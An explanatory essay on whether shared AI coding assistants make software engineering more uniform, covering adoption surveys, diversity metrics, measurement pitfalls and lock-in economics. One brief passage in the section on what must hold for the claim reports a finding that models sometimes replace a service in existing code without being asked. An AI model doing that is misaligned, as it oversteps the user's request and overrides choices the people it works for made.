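# Does Shared Use of AI Coding Assistants Make Engineering Practice More Uniform?

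## What the claim is and how it could come true

A coding assistant is a tool that uses a large language model to suggest or write code. Most professional programmers now work with one, and the most popular assistants run largely on models from two or three companies. The claim is that engineers' designs, tools and coding habits will grow more alike across the field because so many engineers take suggestions from the same few sources.

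Suppose ten teams at ten unconnected companies each start a web application and ask the same assistant to add a database, without naming a product. *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) gives a rough idea of what they would get. It reports what Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, picked in response to 2,430 open-ended requests in four new projects of different kinds. Of the 125 database answers with a clear pick, 58% were for PostgreSQL, 24% for Supabase and 16% for SQLite. Supabase is a hosted service that runs PostgreSQL, so if the teams' results followed the same proportions, on average about eight of the ten would have the same database engine. MongoDB, a well-known product with a quite different design, was never the first choice.

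These picks come from models of early 2026, and such preferences change. In a later test, Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, the older model Sonnet 4.5 wrote its own code instead of picking a product in 11% of answers, while Fable 5 did so in 21%. More basically, the case does not yet show that the assistant made anything more uniform. PostgreSQL is popular, and ten teams working without the assistant might have split in much the same way.

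Homogenisation means that the choices of different people, teams or projects become more alike over time. Ten projects can be nearly identical without having homogenised if ten comparable projects were just as alike a decade ago. Researchers measure homogenisation in several ways, such as by the average difference between two projects, but the result always depends on what they compare and whose work they compare.

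### Four layers and three scales

Similarity is most visible in surface form, the literal text of code: variable names, layout, and the function calls and their order. The next layer is libraries and tools, the ready-made packages, databases and services that a project relies on. Together with the programming language and framework, they make up the project's stack. Approach is the method code uses to solve its problem, regardless of wording. To predict house prices, for example, one analyst may train a neural network and another a set of decision trees. Architecture is how a system is divided into parts and how those parts exchange data. One company may run its shop as a single large program, while another uses thirty small services that send each other messages.

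The layers differ in how hard a choice is to change. A team can rename its variables in an afternoon, whereas moving a running product to another database may take months. One layer can also become more uniform without another doing so. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, compared 61,565 public submissions to machine-learning contests from 2019 to mid-2026. The literal text grew more alike, but Burtch found no evidence that the approaches did. Whether a study finds homogenisation can therefore depend on which layer it measures.

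Engineering practice can be uniform at roughly three scales: within a team, across a company's teams, and across the industry. Teams often aim for uniformity, agreeing on naming rules and a common stack so that anyone can read and repair anyone else's code. Across a company, a shared stack makes it easier to move staff between teams but may suit some products badly. Nobody sets uniformity as a goal for the whole industry, so any uniformity there results from choices people make for local reasons.

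A coding assistant may preserve one team's odd style and still start every new project in the same way. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) reports an experiment in which four coding agents from two providers extended a web service. Coding agents are assistants that edit files and run commands themselves. The experiment covered six small choices, such as whether to write identifiers as integers and whether to return data in a flat or a nested form. When the code contained no earlier example, the agents made the same choice in 359 of 360 runs. When all six existing parts of the service did the opposite, the agents followed the existing code, again in 359 of 360 runs.

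For this reason, a finding at one scale does not carry over to another. Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?*, examined 50 long-lived open-source projects at three dates between 2021 and 2026. They found no consistent rise in how closely functions within the same project resemble each other. This is evidence about similarity within established projects, and it leaves open whether different projects have become more alike.

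### How assistants and agents produce suggestions

A language model generates text one piece at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next piece based on everything so far (the request, the open file, the earlier conversation). The software around it selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model usually follows the programmer's choice of product or method if the request specifies one, and otherwise produces a default that depends on its training and on whatever context the tool supplies. The selection is normally partly random, so the same request can produce different answers, but when one option is much more probable than the others, most answers will still use it.

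DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, distinguishes four ways programmers use these models in its *Survey Questions*: predictive text, which completes code as the programmer types; chat; a collaborative mode for broad, coordinated changes; and an agent mode, in which the AI works in the background and may make changes without direct oversight.

An agent runs the model in a loop. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the actions the model's output calls for, such as opening a file or running a test, and feeds the results back until the task is finished. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, describes how they gather context. OpenAI's agent, Codex, searches the project's files and joins together any AGENTS.md instruction files on the path from the top folder to the current one. The model's input therefore includes the team's written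 rules and existing code, which gives the team a way to override a default, provided it has written something down.

When a chat assistant recommends PostgreSQL, the programmer still has to read the answer, perhaps look up a rival, and set the database up. An agent, as Ong and Vikati describe it, installs the packages, writes the code that connects them and commits the result to the project, so a programmer who disagrees must undo finished work. One request can also cover many choices. Ong points out in *How AI coding agents choose your stack* that an agent asked for a starter application picks a framework, a database, a sign-in system, a test tool and a hosting provider. The programmer may never have thought of some of these as decisions. But in 204 of Ong and Vikati's 2,430 runs, about 8%, Claude Code asked a clarifying question or requested permission without making a clear pick.

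### What must hold for the claim to be true

The claim that shared assistants make practice more uniform is really a chain of four claims:

1. When a request leaves a choice open, the model's suggestions fall on a narrow range of options.
2. People accept those suggestions.
3. The accepted suggestions survive editing, review and later rewriting, and so reach the finished work.
4. They displace choices that would have differed from one another.

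If any one of these fails completely, the conclusion fails. More likely, each holds in part, and the effect gets smaller at each step.

Narrowness is a property of models, and researchers test for it by sending a model many requests and tallying the responses. The evidence for it is fairly strong. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) reviews several such tests. Twist and colleagues found that models systematically prefer certain languages and libraries. Zhang and colleagues found that models favour particular cloud providers and sometimes replace a service in existing code without being asked. These tests cannot show what programmers do with the responses.

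Measuring how often programmers accept suggestions requires usage logs, surveys or experiments with people. Ziegler and colleagues (2022), as cited by Marchezan and colleagues, reported that programmers accepted about 25% of suggestions from GitHub Copilot, an early and popular assistant, without modification. That figure covers short completions, so it is weak evidence about agents. In the *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) from Stack Overflow, the company behind the largest question-and-answer site for programmers, 48% of respondents said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, and only 7% said they trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions. This caution may be only a weak check on acceptance. A programmer can easily verify that a suggested library works, but it is much harder to verify whether another library would have served better, which is the question that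 matters for uniformity.

Whether a model's uniformity survives in people's work can be seen only in what they finish, so the evidence here comes from contest submissions and public repositories (where projects store their code online). Burtch explains why a narrow model need not produce uniform work. People word their requests differently, revise what they get, and keep some choices for themselves. A contestant may, for example, specify the algorithm and leave the loading of the data to the assistant. People's work then converges on the model's default only in the choices they delegate. Burtch offers this as an interpretation of the contest results and did not test it directly, but it fits them, and it implies that the extent of homogenisation depends on how much people delegate. This can vary, since a programmer who wants a bug fixed and does not care how has delegated the choice of approach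 as well.

Displacement is the hardest to establish, because it depends on what people would have done without the assistant. In a hypothetical case where half of all teams would choose product A unaided, the assistant picks A nine times in ten, and half of the teams leave the choice to it, A's share rises from 50% to 70%. If nine teams in ten would have chosen A anyway, its share stays at 90%, even if the model's suggestions are narrow and people readily accept them. To estimate what people would have done without an assistant, researchers either randomly assign people to work with or without one, or track the same kind of work from before assistants existed to the present.

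An assistant can also broaden someone's choices by leading them to tools they would never have tried. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) found that the same programmers used more new libraries and new combinations of libraries when they used AI more. The increases were small, 2.2% and 3.5% at the average level of AI use in the United States at the end of 2024, and the study's design does not establish that AI caused them. Programmers could also become more alike even as each uses a wider range of libraries, since they may all be adding the same ones.

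### How many developers use the same few models

The chain could matter for the industry only if use were both common and concentrated. By 2026 it is both, though surveys disagree on the amounts. *AI Coding Agents* (2026), by JetBrains, a maker of programming software, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 and found that 90% used coding agents at work weekly and 68% daily. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) found that 37% of respondents used agents at work daily in April 2026, up from 14% a year earlier. A few weeks of growth is unlikely to explain so large a gap in daily use. Differences in who answered and what they counted as an agent probably explain more of it.

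Developers' use of AI tools is clearly rising. According to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share using them rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that the survey's respondents choose to take part, so they are not a random sample, and that Stack Overflow reworded the question in 2026.

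On concentration, JetBrains found that 39% of professional developers used Claude Code at work, compared with 21% for GitHub Copilot, 16% for Codex and 12% for the code editor Cursor. Claude Code was the tool that 31% of developers used most. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) also found that Claude Code and Copilot were the leading agents, at 66% and 59%. Those shares are higher, probably because they exclude people who use no agent. Among model suppliers, Anthropic and OpenAI were level and Google was a distant third.

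Counting tools can make the field look more varied than it is. JetBrains' *Annual Highlights 2026* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the model suppliers for the company's AI services, so two teams using different tools may well be getting suggestions from the same model. Models from rival companies may also have the same defaults, as the four agents in *Precedent or Intent?* did.

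In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), developers estimated that agents wrote about 47% of their previous month's work code entirely, while they themselves wrote 38% with some AI help and 27% by hand. (The shares exceed 100% because people answered in ranges.) Self-reports are imprecise, but a measurement from before agents became common also suggests that AI writes a substantial share of code. Daniotti and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and estimated that, by December 2024, AI wrote 30% of the Python functions that American contributors published on GitHub, the main host for public code. Use also varies by programming language. JetBrains found that agents write 54% to 55% of the code of developers who work mainly in Go, JavaScript or TypeScript, while C and C++ developers still write 38% of theirs by hand. If homogenisation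 is under way, it should appear in web development sooner than in operating systems.

### Convergence before AI

Engineering practice was becoming more uniform long before AI coding assistants. Companies and language communities published style guides, and later programs that reformat code to match them. A popular framework prescribes much of the layout of every application that uses it. Question-and-answer sites showed everyone who searched for the same problem the same few highly rated snippets.

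Assistants now compete with those older common sources. In survey results Stack Overflow published in October 2026, 83% of respondents still searched online for answers, 70% asked an AI, and 64% visited Stack Overflow less for simple questions. So one shared source is partly replacing another. This may still make practice more uniform, because a page of answers shows several solutions, with votes and objections, whereas an assistant often presents one.

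The use of 42 as a random seed illustrates how AI may add to convergence that was already under way. Programs that use random numbers often fix a starting value, the seed, so that others can reproduce the results. Programmers generally consider the particular value unimportant, and many chose 42 as a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. In the contest submissions that Burtch studied, about 42% of those that set a seed already used this value when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the share had been rising by 0.3 percentage points a month. At that pace it would have reached about 56% by May 2026, but it reached 92%. The gap of about 36 points is a first estimate of what AI added in this one harmless case, assuming the old trend would have continued unchanged.

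That assumption is not always safe. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that developers now learn from fewer online resources than they did a few years ago, whether or not they use AI. A comparison that attributed all of that decline to assistants would overstate their effect.

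## Measuring how alike engineering choices are

Researchers can count some engineering choices by name, such as which database, web framework or cloud provider a team uses. Other choices exist only as code, so researchers must turn each program into numbers before comparing programs. The two kinds of choice need different tools, though one formula is used for both.

### Countable choices

Suppose a survey records which database each of many projects uses, and write p₁, p₂ and so on for the databases' shares. The Shannon entropy of the shares is

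H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where Σ means adding up over all the databases and ln is the natural logarithm. H is zero when every project uses the same database and highest when all the databases are equally popular. It is awkward to read as an amount of diversity, however. If eight equally popular databases shrink to four, H drops from 2.08 to 1.39, which is a fall of a third, although half of the options have gone. The exponential, exp(H), falls from 8 to 4. When shares are unequal, exp(H) gives the effective number of options: how many equally popular ones would be just as diverse.

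The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure market concentration, is the sum of the squared shares, Σ pᵢ². In a large population it equals the chance that two projects picked at random use the same option, so a higher value means projects are more alike.

Suppose four databases are used by 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of projects, and some years later one is no longer used and the other three have shares of 80%, 10% and 10%. The effective number of databases falls from about 3.6 to about 1.9. The index, which is the chance that two randomly chosen projects use the same database, rises from 0.30 to 0.66. Counting databases would show only a fall from four to three and miss most of the change.

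The two measures can also disagree about which of two markets is more uniform:

| Shares | Options | exp(H) | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 20, 10% | 4 | 3.6 | 0.30 |
| 80, 10, 10% | 3 | 1.9 | 0.66 |
| 50, 50% | 2 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 75%, and 25 options with 1% each | 26 | 3.9 | 0.57 |

By effective number, the last market is almost twice as diverse as the one with an even split, but by the Herfindahl index it is more concentrated, because the index squares each share and so small shares add almost nothing to it. Both measures belong to a family called Hill numbers, given by (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)), which *Diversity time-period and diversity-time-area relationships exemplified by the human microbiome* applies to bacteria. Setting q to 0 gives the plain count, letting q approach 1 gives exp(H), and setting q to 2 gives one divided by the Herfindahl index. The index is better for someone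 who fears that one faulty product could hit most of the industry, while someone who fears that alternatives are dying out needs a lower q, at which rare options still count.

All of these numbers depend on what counts as a separate option. In Ong and Vikati's test of Claude Code, the effective number of databases chosen is about 2.8 if Supabase counts as its own product and about 1.7 if it counts as PostgreSQL. Van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, separates diversity into variety (the number of types), balance (how evenly items are spread across them) and disparity (how much the types differ from one another). The effective number reflects variety and balance but treats all types as equally different, so researchers must decide which options are different enough to list separately before they calculate it.

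Balance is easy to overlook when the options are ideas. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*, Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay (2026) had twenty students solve programming tasks with and without GitHub Copilot, and two researchers identified the main idea behind each solution. The number of distinct ideas was about the same in both conditions, but as Saghi and colleagues note, that count doesn't show how many people used each idea. For example, if ten programmers use two ideas, the count is two however they divide, but the effective number is 2 if they divide five and five and about 1.4 if they divide nine and one.

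### Variety within teams and between them

Ecologists who sample plots of a forest distinguish the diversity inside an average plot from the diversity between plots. When both are effective numbers of the exp(H) kind, they multiply:

total diversity = average diversity within groups × diversity between groups

Van Dam explains the second factor as the number of groups that would produce the observed total diversity if the groups had nothing in common and each were as diverse as the average group. It equals 1 when all groups have the same composition.

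Suppose two teams of equal size each divide their work evenly between two tools, one team using x and y and the other z and w. Diversity within each team is 2 and total diversity is 4, so diversity between teams is 2. Both teams then adopt the same assistant and end up using x, y and z evenly. Diversity within each team rises to 3, so the assistant has broadened practice within each team. But total diversity falls from 4 to 3, because nobody uses w any more, and diversity between teams falls to 1, its minimum.

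Daniotti and colleagues found an increase in libraries per programmer, but this concerns only the first factor and doesn't show that total variety increased. A fall in total variety also doesn't necessarily mean that groups no longer differ. In *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, Tamura and Tsugawa (2026) found that names in recent public projects vary less overall, but that in most of the languages they studied, close collaborators still name things more alike than strangers do.

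Many studies average the similarity of all pairs without using groups. Van Dam shows what this can miss with an example about industries and occupations that also applies to projects and libraries. Three projects use three libraries each. In one version, all three projects share a single library and each has two of its own. In the other, each pair of projects shares a different library. Any two projects in either version have one library in common out of the five they use between them, so every measure based on pairwise similarity gives both versions the same score. Van Dam's own diversity measure, which is calculated from the libraries of all three projects together, is slightly higher for the first version (2.08 against 1.89) because that version has seven libraries rather than six. But a single faulty library would reach every project only in the first version, so a diversity score is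 a poor substitute for counting how many projects depend on the same library.

### Turning code into distances

To compare programs by their text, software splits each file into tokens, the smallest units of code, such as a name, a number or a bracket. Counting the tokens turns every file into a long list of numbers, with one entry for each token that occurs anywhere in the collection. A method called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) then adjusts the counts so that distinctive tokens weigh more. In a common form, the weight of a token in a file is

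(1 + ln tf) × ln(N / df)

where tf is how often the token occurs in that file, N is the number of files and df is the number of files that contain it. Among 10,000 files, a function name that appears in 100 gets a second factor of 4.6, while one that appears in 9,000 gets 0.1. Burtch applied this kind of weighting to single tokens and to pairs of neighbouring tokens, kept the top 20,000 of these features, and compressed the result to 1,024 numbers per submission.

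The usual way to compare two such lists, a and b, is cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (a·b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a·b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the lists when treated as vectors. The distance is 0 when the two files contain the same weighted mix of tokens, and 1 when they have no tokens in common. Before compression, the weights are never negative, so the distance can't exceed 1. Because the measure compares literal tokens, renaming every variable in a program can move it far from the original, even though the program behaves the same.

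Syntax-tree measures reduce this problem. A syntax tree shows how the parts of a program nest: a function contains a loop, which contains an assignment. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, proposed a score for comparing a generated program with a reference solution:

CodeBLEU = α·BLEU + β·BLEU_weighted + γ·Match_tree + δ·Match_dataflow

CodeBLEU compares a program with a reference program by combining four measures. The first, BLEU, comes from machine translation and measures the overlap in short runs of tokens. The second is a version of BLEU that gives the programming language's keywords five times the weight of other tokens. The third is the share of the reference's syntax subtrees that also occur in the other program, ignoring the names of variables and functions. The fourth compares which variables get their values from which others. In their worked examples, Ren and colleagues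 give each measure a weight of 0.25.

One of those examples compares two functions that differ only in the name of a variable, c in one and d in the other. The two token scores are 75.71 and 76.46, the tree and data-flow scores are both 100, and the average is 88.04. In another, two functions that should compute a mean differ only in that one returns y and the other x. BLEU is 95.47 and the tree match is again 100, although one function gives the wrong answer. Only the data-flow score reflects the difference. Marchezan and colleagues removed that score for their study of open-source projects, because they wanted to measure only form, and averaged the other three. Their version would give about 84 for the pair that differs only in a variable name, so it still partly measures naming.

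CodeBLEU also requires code that a parser can read, which people working without an assistant do not always write. In the experiment by Saghi and colleagues, seven of the 40 unassisted solutions were pseudocode or plain English, compared with none of the 40 assisted ones. They instead used an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a piece of text or code. The network is trained to place items with similar content close together. Both they and Burtch used voyage-code-3, a Voyage AI model that developers use to search code. A good search tool has to find code that does the right job whatever its wording, so the distance between two embeddings should reflect differences in approach more than differences in surface form.

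A high similarity score between embeddings doesn't indicate how two pieces of code are alike. Marchezan and colleagues used two other models, CodeBERT and CodeT5, further trained to recognise functions that do the same job but are written differently. They describe two functions from one project with a high cosine similarity of 0.8 but a syntax score of only 0.3. Both functions contain the same check for whether a window displays an image. One then reports whether all the selected windows pass the check, while the other installs it as a filter and selects every window. The functions share a step but are not interchangeable, despite their high cosine similarity.

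A researcher can also choose the features by hand. Tamura and Tsugawa described the names in each project with 27 numbers: nine properties, such as average length and the share of names written with underscores, each measured for functions, parameters and variables. They scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 and took the average straight-line distance between projects. They used the same scaling for all periods because scaling each quarter separately would stretch a quarter with little variation to fill the whole range, hiding much of any decline in distance. Hand-picked features make it easy to see what changed, but the average distance shows only whether projects have moved closer together, so a researcher still has to look at the individual features to find out which style they have moved towards.

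### Effective rank

Average distance does not measure how submissions are grouped. If fifty submissions formed two tight clusters far apart, one for each of two standard solutions, about half of all pairs would be far apart. The average distance would then be large, even though the contest had produced only two ideas. Effective rank is meant for this situation and estimates the number of independent directions in which the submissions differ.

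The calculation starts with a table that has one row per submission and one column per number in its embedding. After subtracting the average row, a standard procedure called singular value decomposition finds the direction along which the submissions spread most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. Each direction k has a singular value s_k, and the square of s_k is proportional to the variance along that direction. Burtch computes

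p_k = s_k² / Σ s_j²,  effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k)

This is the effective number again, calculated from shares of variance instead of market shares. The two tight clusters would score close to 1, because nearly all the variance lies along the line between them. The highest possible score for 50 submissions is 49, because subtracting the average leaves at most 49 independent directions.

Roy and Vetterli (2007) introduced the measure for signal processing in *The Effective Rank* and proved that it always lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, the number of directions with any spread. One of their examples has four quantities arranged in a ring, with a correlation of ρ between neighbours and ρ² between opposites. Their formula gives an effective rank of 4 when ρ is 0, about 3.1 when it is 0.5, and about 1.9 when it is 0.8, which means the four quantities then vary almost as if there were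 two. The ordinary rank is 4 in all three cases.

Their definition uses singular values without squaring them. It agrees with Burtch's version when applied to a table of correlations or variances, as in the ring example, but not when applied directly to a table of embeddings. For example, singular values of 3 and 1 give an effective rank of about 1.8 without squaring and 1.4 with it. Effective ranks from different studies are therefore comparable only if the researchers applied the same version to the same kind of table.

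### Testing whether the measures separate naming from method

Burtch's main claim is that the text of contest submissions converged while their approaches did not. Supporting it requires one measure that tracks wording and another that tracks method. To check that the measures did this, Burtch wrote 25 artificial machine-learning programs in the style of contest entries, one for each combination of five modelling methods and five conventions for naming variables. Everything else in the programs stayed the same, and the names were deliberately vague so that they gave no hint of the method.

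Among the 25 programs, 50 pairs share a method but not a naming convention, and another 50 share a naming convention but not a method. Their average distances were:

| Pair of programs | Embedding (voyage-code-3) | TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, different names | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Different method, same names | 0.27 | 0.10 |

In the embedding, changing the method moved a program nine times as far as changing all its names. TF-IDF showed the reverse, with the name changes moving it more than seven times as far as the method change. Embedding distance alone correctly separated all pairs with a shared method from the rest, and TF-IDF distance did the same for pairs with a shared naming convention.

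This is good evidence that the two measures respond to different things, and few studies of homogenisation include such a check. But each artificial program differs from the next by a whole modelling method or not at all, whereas real contestants may use the same method and differ in how they prepare the data or combine several models. The test does not establish how sensitive the embedding is to a gradual narrowing in those choices. Burtch partly addressed this by repeating the analysis with a second embedding, from Cohere, and with a TF-IDF measure based on runs of characters. Each gave the same result as the measure it replaced.

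Burtch also removed comments from the real submissions and replaced every random seed with the same placeholder. Otherwise, the growing use of 42 as a seed would by itself have made the submissions look more alike.

### How comparisons go wrong

Small samples look less varied than large ones. If four databases have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, five random projects will include 2.8 of them on average, while fifty will almost always include all four. A researcher who compared five projects from 2020 with fifty from 2026 would see variety growing even if the shares had not changed. Effective rank can also rise with sample size, because each added submission may point in a new direction. Burtch therefore left out contests with fewer than 50 submissions, drew three random samples of 50 from each remaining contest, and averaged the results. Average pairwise distance does not drift upwards as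 samples grow, but it is noisy in small groups, so Burtch set a minimum of 20 submissions for that measure.

Counting pairs also makes a study look more precise than it is. Fifty solutions form 1,225 pairs, but one unusual solution affects 49 of them, so the pairs are far from independent. Saghi and colleagues therefore gave each solution a single number, its average distance to the others. They then shuffled the labels "assisted" and "unassisted" among solutions to the same question 1,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed.

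A more basic difficulty is that programs for different tasks differ no matter who writes them. If the industry went from building many kinds of software to building mostly chatbots, its code would become more alike even if chatbots were as varied as ever. Burtch compares only submissions to the same contest, and Saghi and colleagues compare only solutions to the same question. Projects in public repositories have no such shared task. Tamura and Tsugawa compare projects in the same language that began in the same quarter, which rules out some differences, but the projects' purposes may still have changed over the years.

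Even with a fixed task, mistakes can make solutions look more diverse. Correct solutions usually resemble one another, but there can be many ways to be wrong, so an assistant that only prevented errors would seem to narrow people's thinking. In the experiment by Saghi and colleagues, two experts rated every solution and judged 11 of the 40 unassisted ones incorrect, compared with 7 of the 40 assisted ones. The comparison of diversity included only solutions that were at least partly correct, which removes the main bias but perhaps not all of it. An unfinished sketch and a complete program may be far apart in an embedding even when they share the same idea, and the unassisted group contained more sketches. Burtch's validation does not address this problem, because it varied names and methods but not how complete the programs were.

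Embeddings tend to crowd together because those of nearly all pieces of code share a large common component, which makes any two look similar. In two dimensions, for example, the arrows (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine distance of only 0.02. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a distance of 2, the largest possible. In Burtch's data, two random submissions had an average distance of only 0.47 before Burtch subtracted the average of the whole collection. Afterwards, no single direction accounted for more than 6.4% of the variance, and distances within contests ranged from about 0.14 to 1.06. This makes it less likely that the embedding showed no convergence merely because all the distances fell in a narrow range.

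The last problem affects studies that compare each item only with its closest matches. Comparing every function in a large project with every other takes too long, so Marchezan and colleagues looked up the 20 nearest neighbours of each function and measured the similarity of those pairs. That similarity tends to rise with the number of functions searched, even if the code is no more uniform. If 1,000 points are scattered at random along a one-metre line, the average distance from a point to its nearest neighbour is half a millimetre. With 10,000 points, it is a twentieth of a millimetre, although the points are still scattered at random.

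Their earliest snapshot, from 2021, contained about a million functions. For 2024 and 2026 they used only newly added functions, about 100,000 and 90,000. The older code therefore had roughly ten times as many candidates for a close match, which would make it look more repetitive even if programmers' habits had stayed the same. Marchezan and colleagues acknowledge this bias, which could hide a real increase in similarity after 2021 or account for part of the decrease they found in Java. The comparison between 2024 and 2026 is much more reliable because the two pools are nearly the same size. Drawing equal numbers of functions at random from every period would remove the effect of pool size, but the 2021 sample would still come from code accumulated over many years and the later samples from recent additions.

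## Arguments for and against uniform practice

Whether more uniform practice matters depends on how useful the variety was. If two teams name their variables differently, neither benefits, and anyone who works on both projects loses a little time. But both teams may benefit from storing the same kind of data in different ways, provided each learns how the other's approach turned out.

### What teams gain from working alike

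The most obvious benefit of uniform practice is that people can more easily work on code they did not write. A new team member spends the first weeks learning the project's names, folders and tools, and someone who used the same ones in a previous job can skip much of that. An employer with a widely used stack can choose among more applicants who need little training, and engineers who know that stack can work for more employers. It is also easier to find help with popular tools. If a widely used framework produces a strange error message, somebody has probably explained it online, whereas the user of a rare one may have to read its source code.

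Some of these benefits are smaller among people who rarely work together. Tamura and Tsugawa point out that conventions make coordination easier and often form locally, among people who deal with one another. A team gains a lot when its members format code alike, but very little from strangers also using that format.

Standards also reduce the work of connecting software tools. Connecting ten code editors to ten programming languages separately would take a hundred connectors, but only twenty if they all followed one protocol. Microsoft published such a protocol, the Language Server Protocol, in 2016. A shared protocol allows variety in the editors and languages that use it, since the maker of an eleventh editor has to write only one connector to support every language.

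A product has a network effect if each additional user makes it more valuable to the others. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of track gauge, which is more valuable to a railway when more of the connecting railways use it. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, by Liebowitz and Margolis, gives the example of video recorders, whose owners could swap tapes and rent films only in their own format. Popularity can also improve the product itself. Arthur (1983) notes in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* that experience with a technology often leads to better versions of it, as happened with supersonic aircraft. Software has both effects, since users of a popular library share plug-ins and their fault reports improve the library.

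Because of network effects, teams that choose their own tools may standardise too little. Suppose a team would save five hours a month with an unusual tool, but its nine neighbouring teams would each save an hour if it used the common one. The team picks the unusual tool, and the ten teams together lose four hours a month. An assistant that nudged the team towards the common tool would leave the group better off.

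### Exploration and exploitation

These savings come early, and the team that standardises usually gets a share of them. The costs of uniformity are easier to neglect. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) distinguishes exploitation (refining and using what already works) from exploration (searching for something better). The returns from exploration are less certain, come later, and often go to somebody else. Each improvement in a familiar method also makes trying another less attractive. Organisations that learn from experience therefore tend to drift towards exploiting too much.

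March illustrated this with a computer simulation of an organisation that has 50 members and a handbook recording what the organisation accepts as true (March calls it the organisational code). The world consists of 30 yes-or-no facts, which nobody can check directly. At the start, the handbook is blank and the members hold random beliefs. In every round, members may adopt the handbook's version of any fact on which they disagree with it. Meanwhile, the members who are right about more facts than the handbook shift it towards the majority view among them.

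Eventually every member's beliefs match the handbook and learning stops, even if some of those beliefs are false. The final beliefs were more accurate when members learned from the handbook slowly, because it can improve only through people who still disagree with it. They were most accurate when members learned slowly and the handbook changed quickly. At any given average speed, a mix of fast and slow learners did better than members who all learned at the same rate. But until everyone agreed, the fast learners had the more accurate beliefs while the slow ones supplied most of the improvements, so members have no obvious personal reason to learn slowly.

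In another version, each fact had a 2% chance of flipping each round. The handbook's accuracy rose, then fell to no better than chance, because by then everyone held the same beliefs and nobody noticed the changes. When newcomers with random beliefs replaced about a tenth of the members each round, the handbook stayed moderately accurate. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they brought different beliefs.

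Like the handbook, a widely used assistant makes suggestions that many people adopt, and it may also learn from those people if new models train on the code they publish. The comparison is weaker where engineers can check facts for themselves, by running a test or timing a query, because they can then correct a shared error without a dissenter's help. March's result is therefore more worrying for choices whose consequences take years to appear, such as how to divide a system into services, than for choices that a test can settle in a minute.

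In March's other model, competitors vie for a prize that only the best result wins. A higher average always helps against one rival, but the spread of possible results matters more as the number of rivals grows. Suppose results follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of a hundred rivals will typically score about 2.5, which an ordinary competitor has a 0.62% chance of beating. If a tool raises that competitor's average to 0.3 but reduces the standard deviation to 0.8, the chance falls by about half, to 0.30%. March concludes that several independent projects may have an advantage over a single coordinated one in such a contest, even if their average is lower.

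### Lock-in and its critics

Exploration has little value if nobody can switch to what the explorers find. Arthur's model shows how a standard might become entrenched without being the best. Page's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In* credits an expanded 1989 version of the argument with showing that the old claim that markets choose the best technology holds only under certain conditions.

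In the model, people adopt one of two products, A or B, one after another and in random order. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Everyone chooses once and keeps the choice. What a person gets from a product is

payoff = own liking for it + (benefit per earlier adopter × number of earlier adopters)

Suppose people value their favourite of two products, A and B, 10 points more than the other, and each earlier adopter of a product adds 1 point to its value. Someone who prefers A will choose it unless B is more than 10 adopters ahead. At first the lead shifts back and forth like a running tally of coin tosses. Once either product is 11 adopters ahead, which takes 121 adoptions on average, everyone chooses it. Each product has a 50% chance of winning, and which one wins depends only on the order in which people arrive.

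A small push can have a large effect in this model. If one adopter in ten leaves the choice to an assistant that always picks A, and the others' preferences split evenly, A gets 55% of adoptions in the early phase instead of 50%. Its chance of taking the market rises from 50% to about 90%, according to the formula for biased walks in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*.

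The winner may also be the worse product. In a simple example, all users are alike and choose between two frameworks. Framework P is worth 10 points to its first user, plus one point for each earlier user. Framework Q is worth 4 points to its first user, plus three points for each earlier user. Everyone picks P, and the first ten users get 145 points in total, although they would have got 175 if they had all picked Q. The eleventh user still has no reason to switch to Q, which would be worth 4 points to them, while P is now worth 20.

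Arthur's result depends on benefits that keep growing as a product spreads. If they level off, as they probably do in software, both products can survive. One more user makes little difference to a database that already has millions, so the model fits a contest between two new libraries better than one between two established databases. Arthur gives the 1950s programming language FORTRAN and the QWERTY keyboard as examples of sound early choices that later became hard to leave.

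Liebowitz and Margolis object that stories of this type treat three different claims as one. An early choice may have lasting effects and still have been as good as any other. It may turn out badly for reasons nobody could have known at the time. Or people may have passed up a better option that they knew about and could feasibly have reached. The market made a correctable error only in the last case, and Liebowitz and Margolis argue that convincing examples of it are hard to find.

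Much of Liebowitz and Margolis's argument concerns what counts as feasible. Staying with a worse format is the right choice if moving everyone to a better one would cost more than it saved, and if it would save more, somebody has a reason to organise the move. The economist Paul David had repeated a claim that typists who retrained on the rival Dvorak keyboard recovered the cost within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis regard the whole QWERTY story as highly problematic, and if the ten-day figure is right, it is unclear why employers did not retrain their typists and keep the gain.

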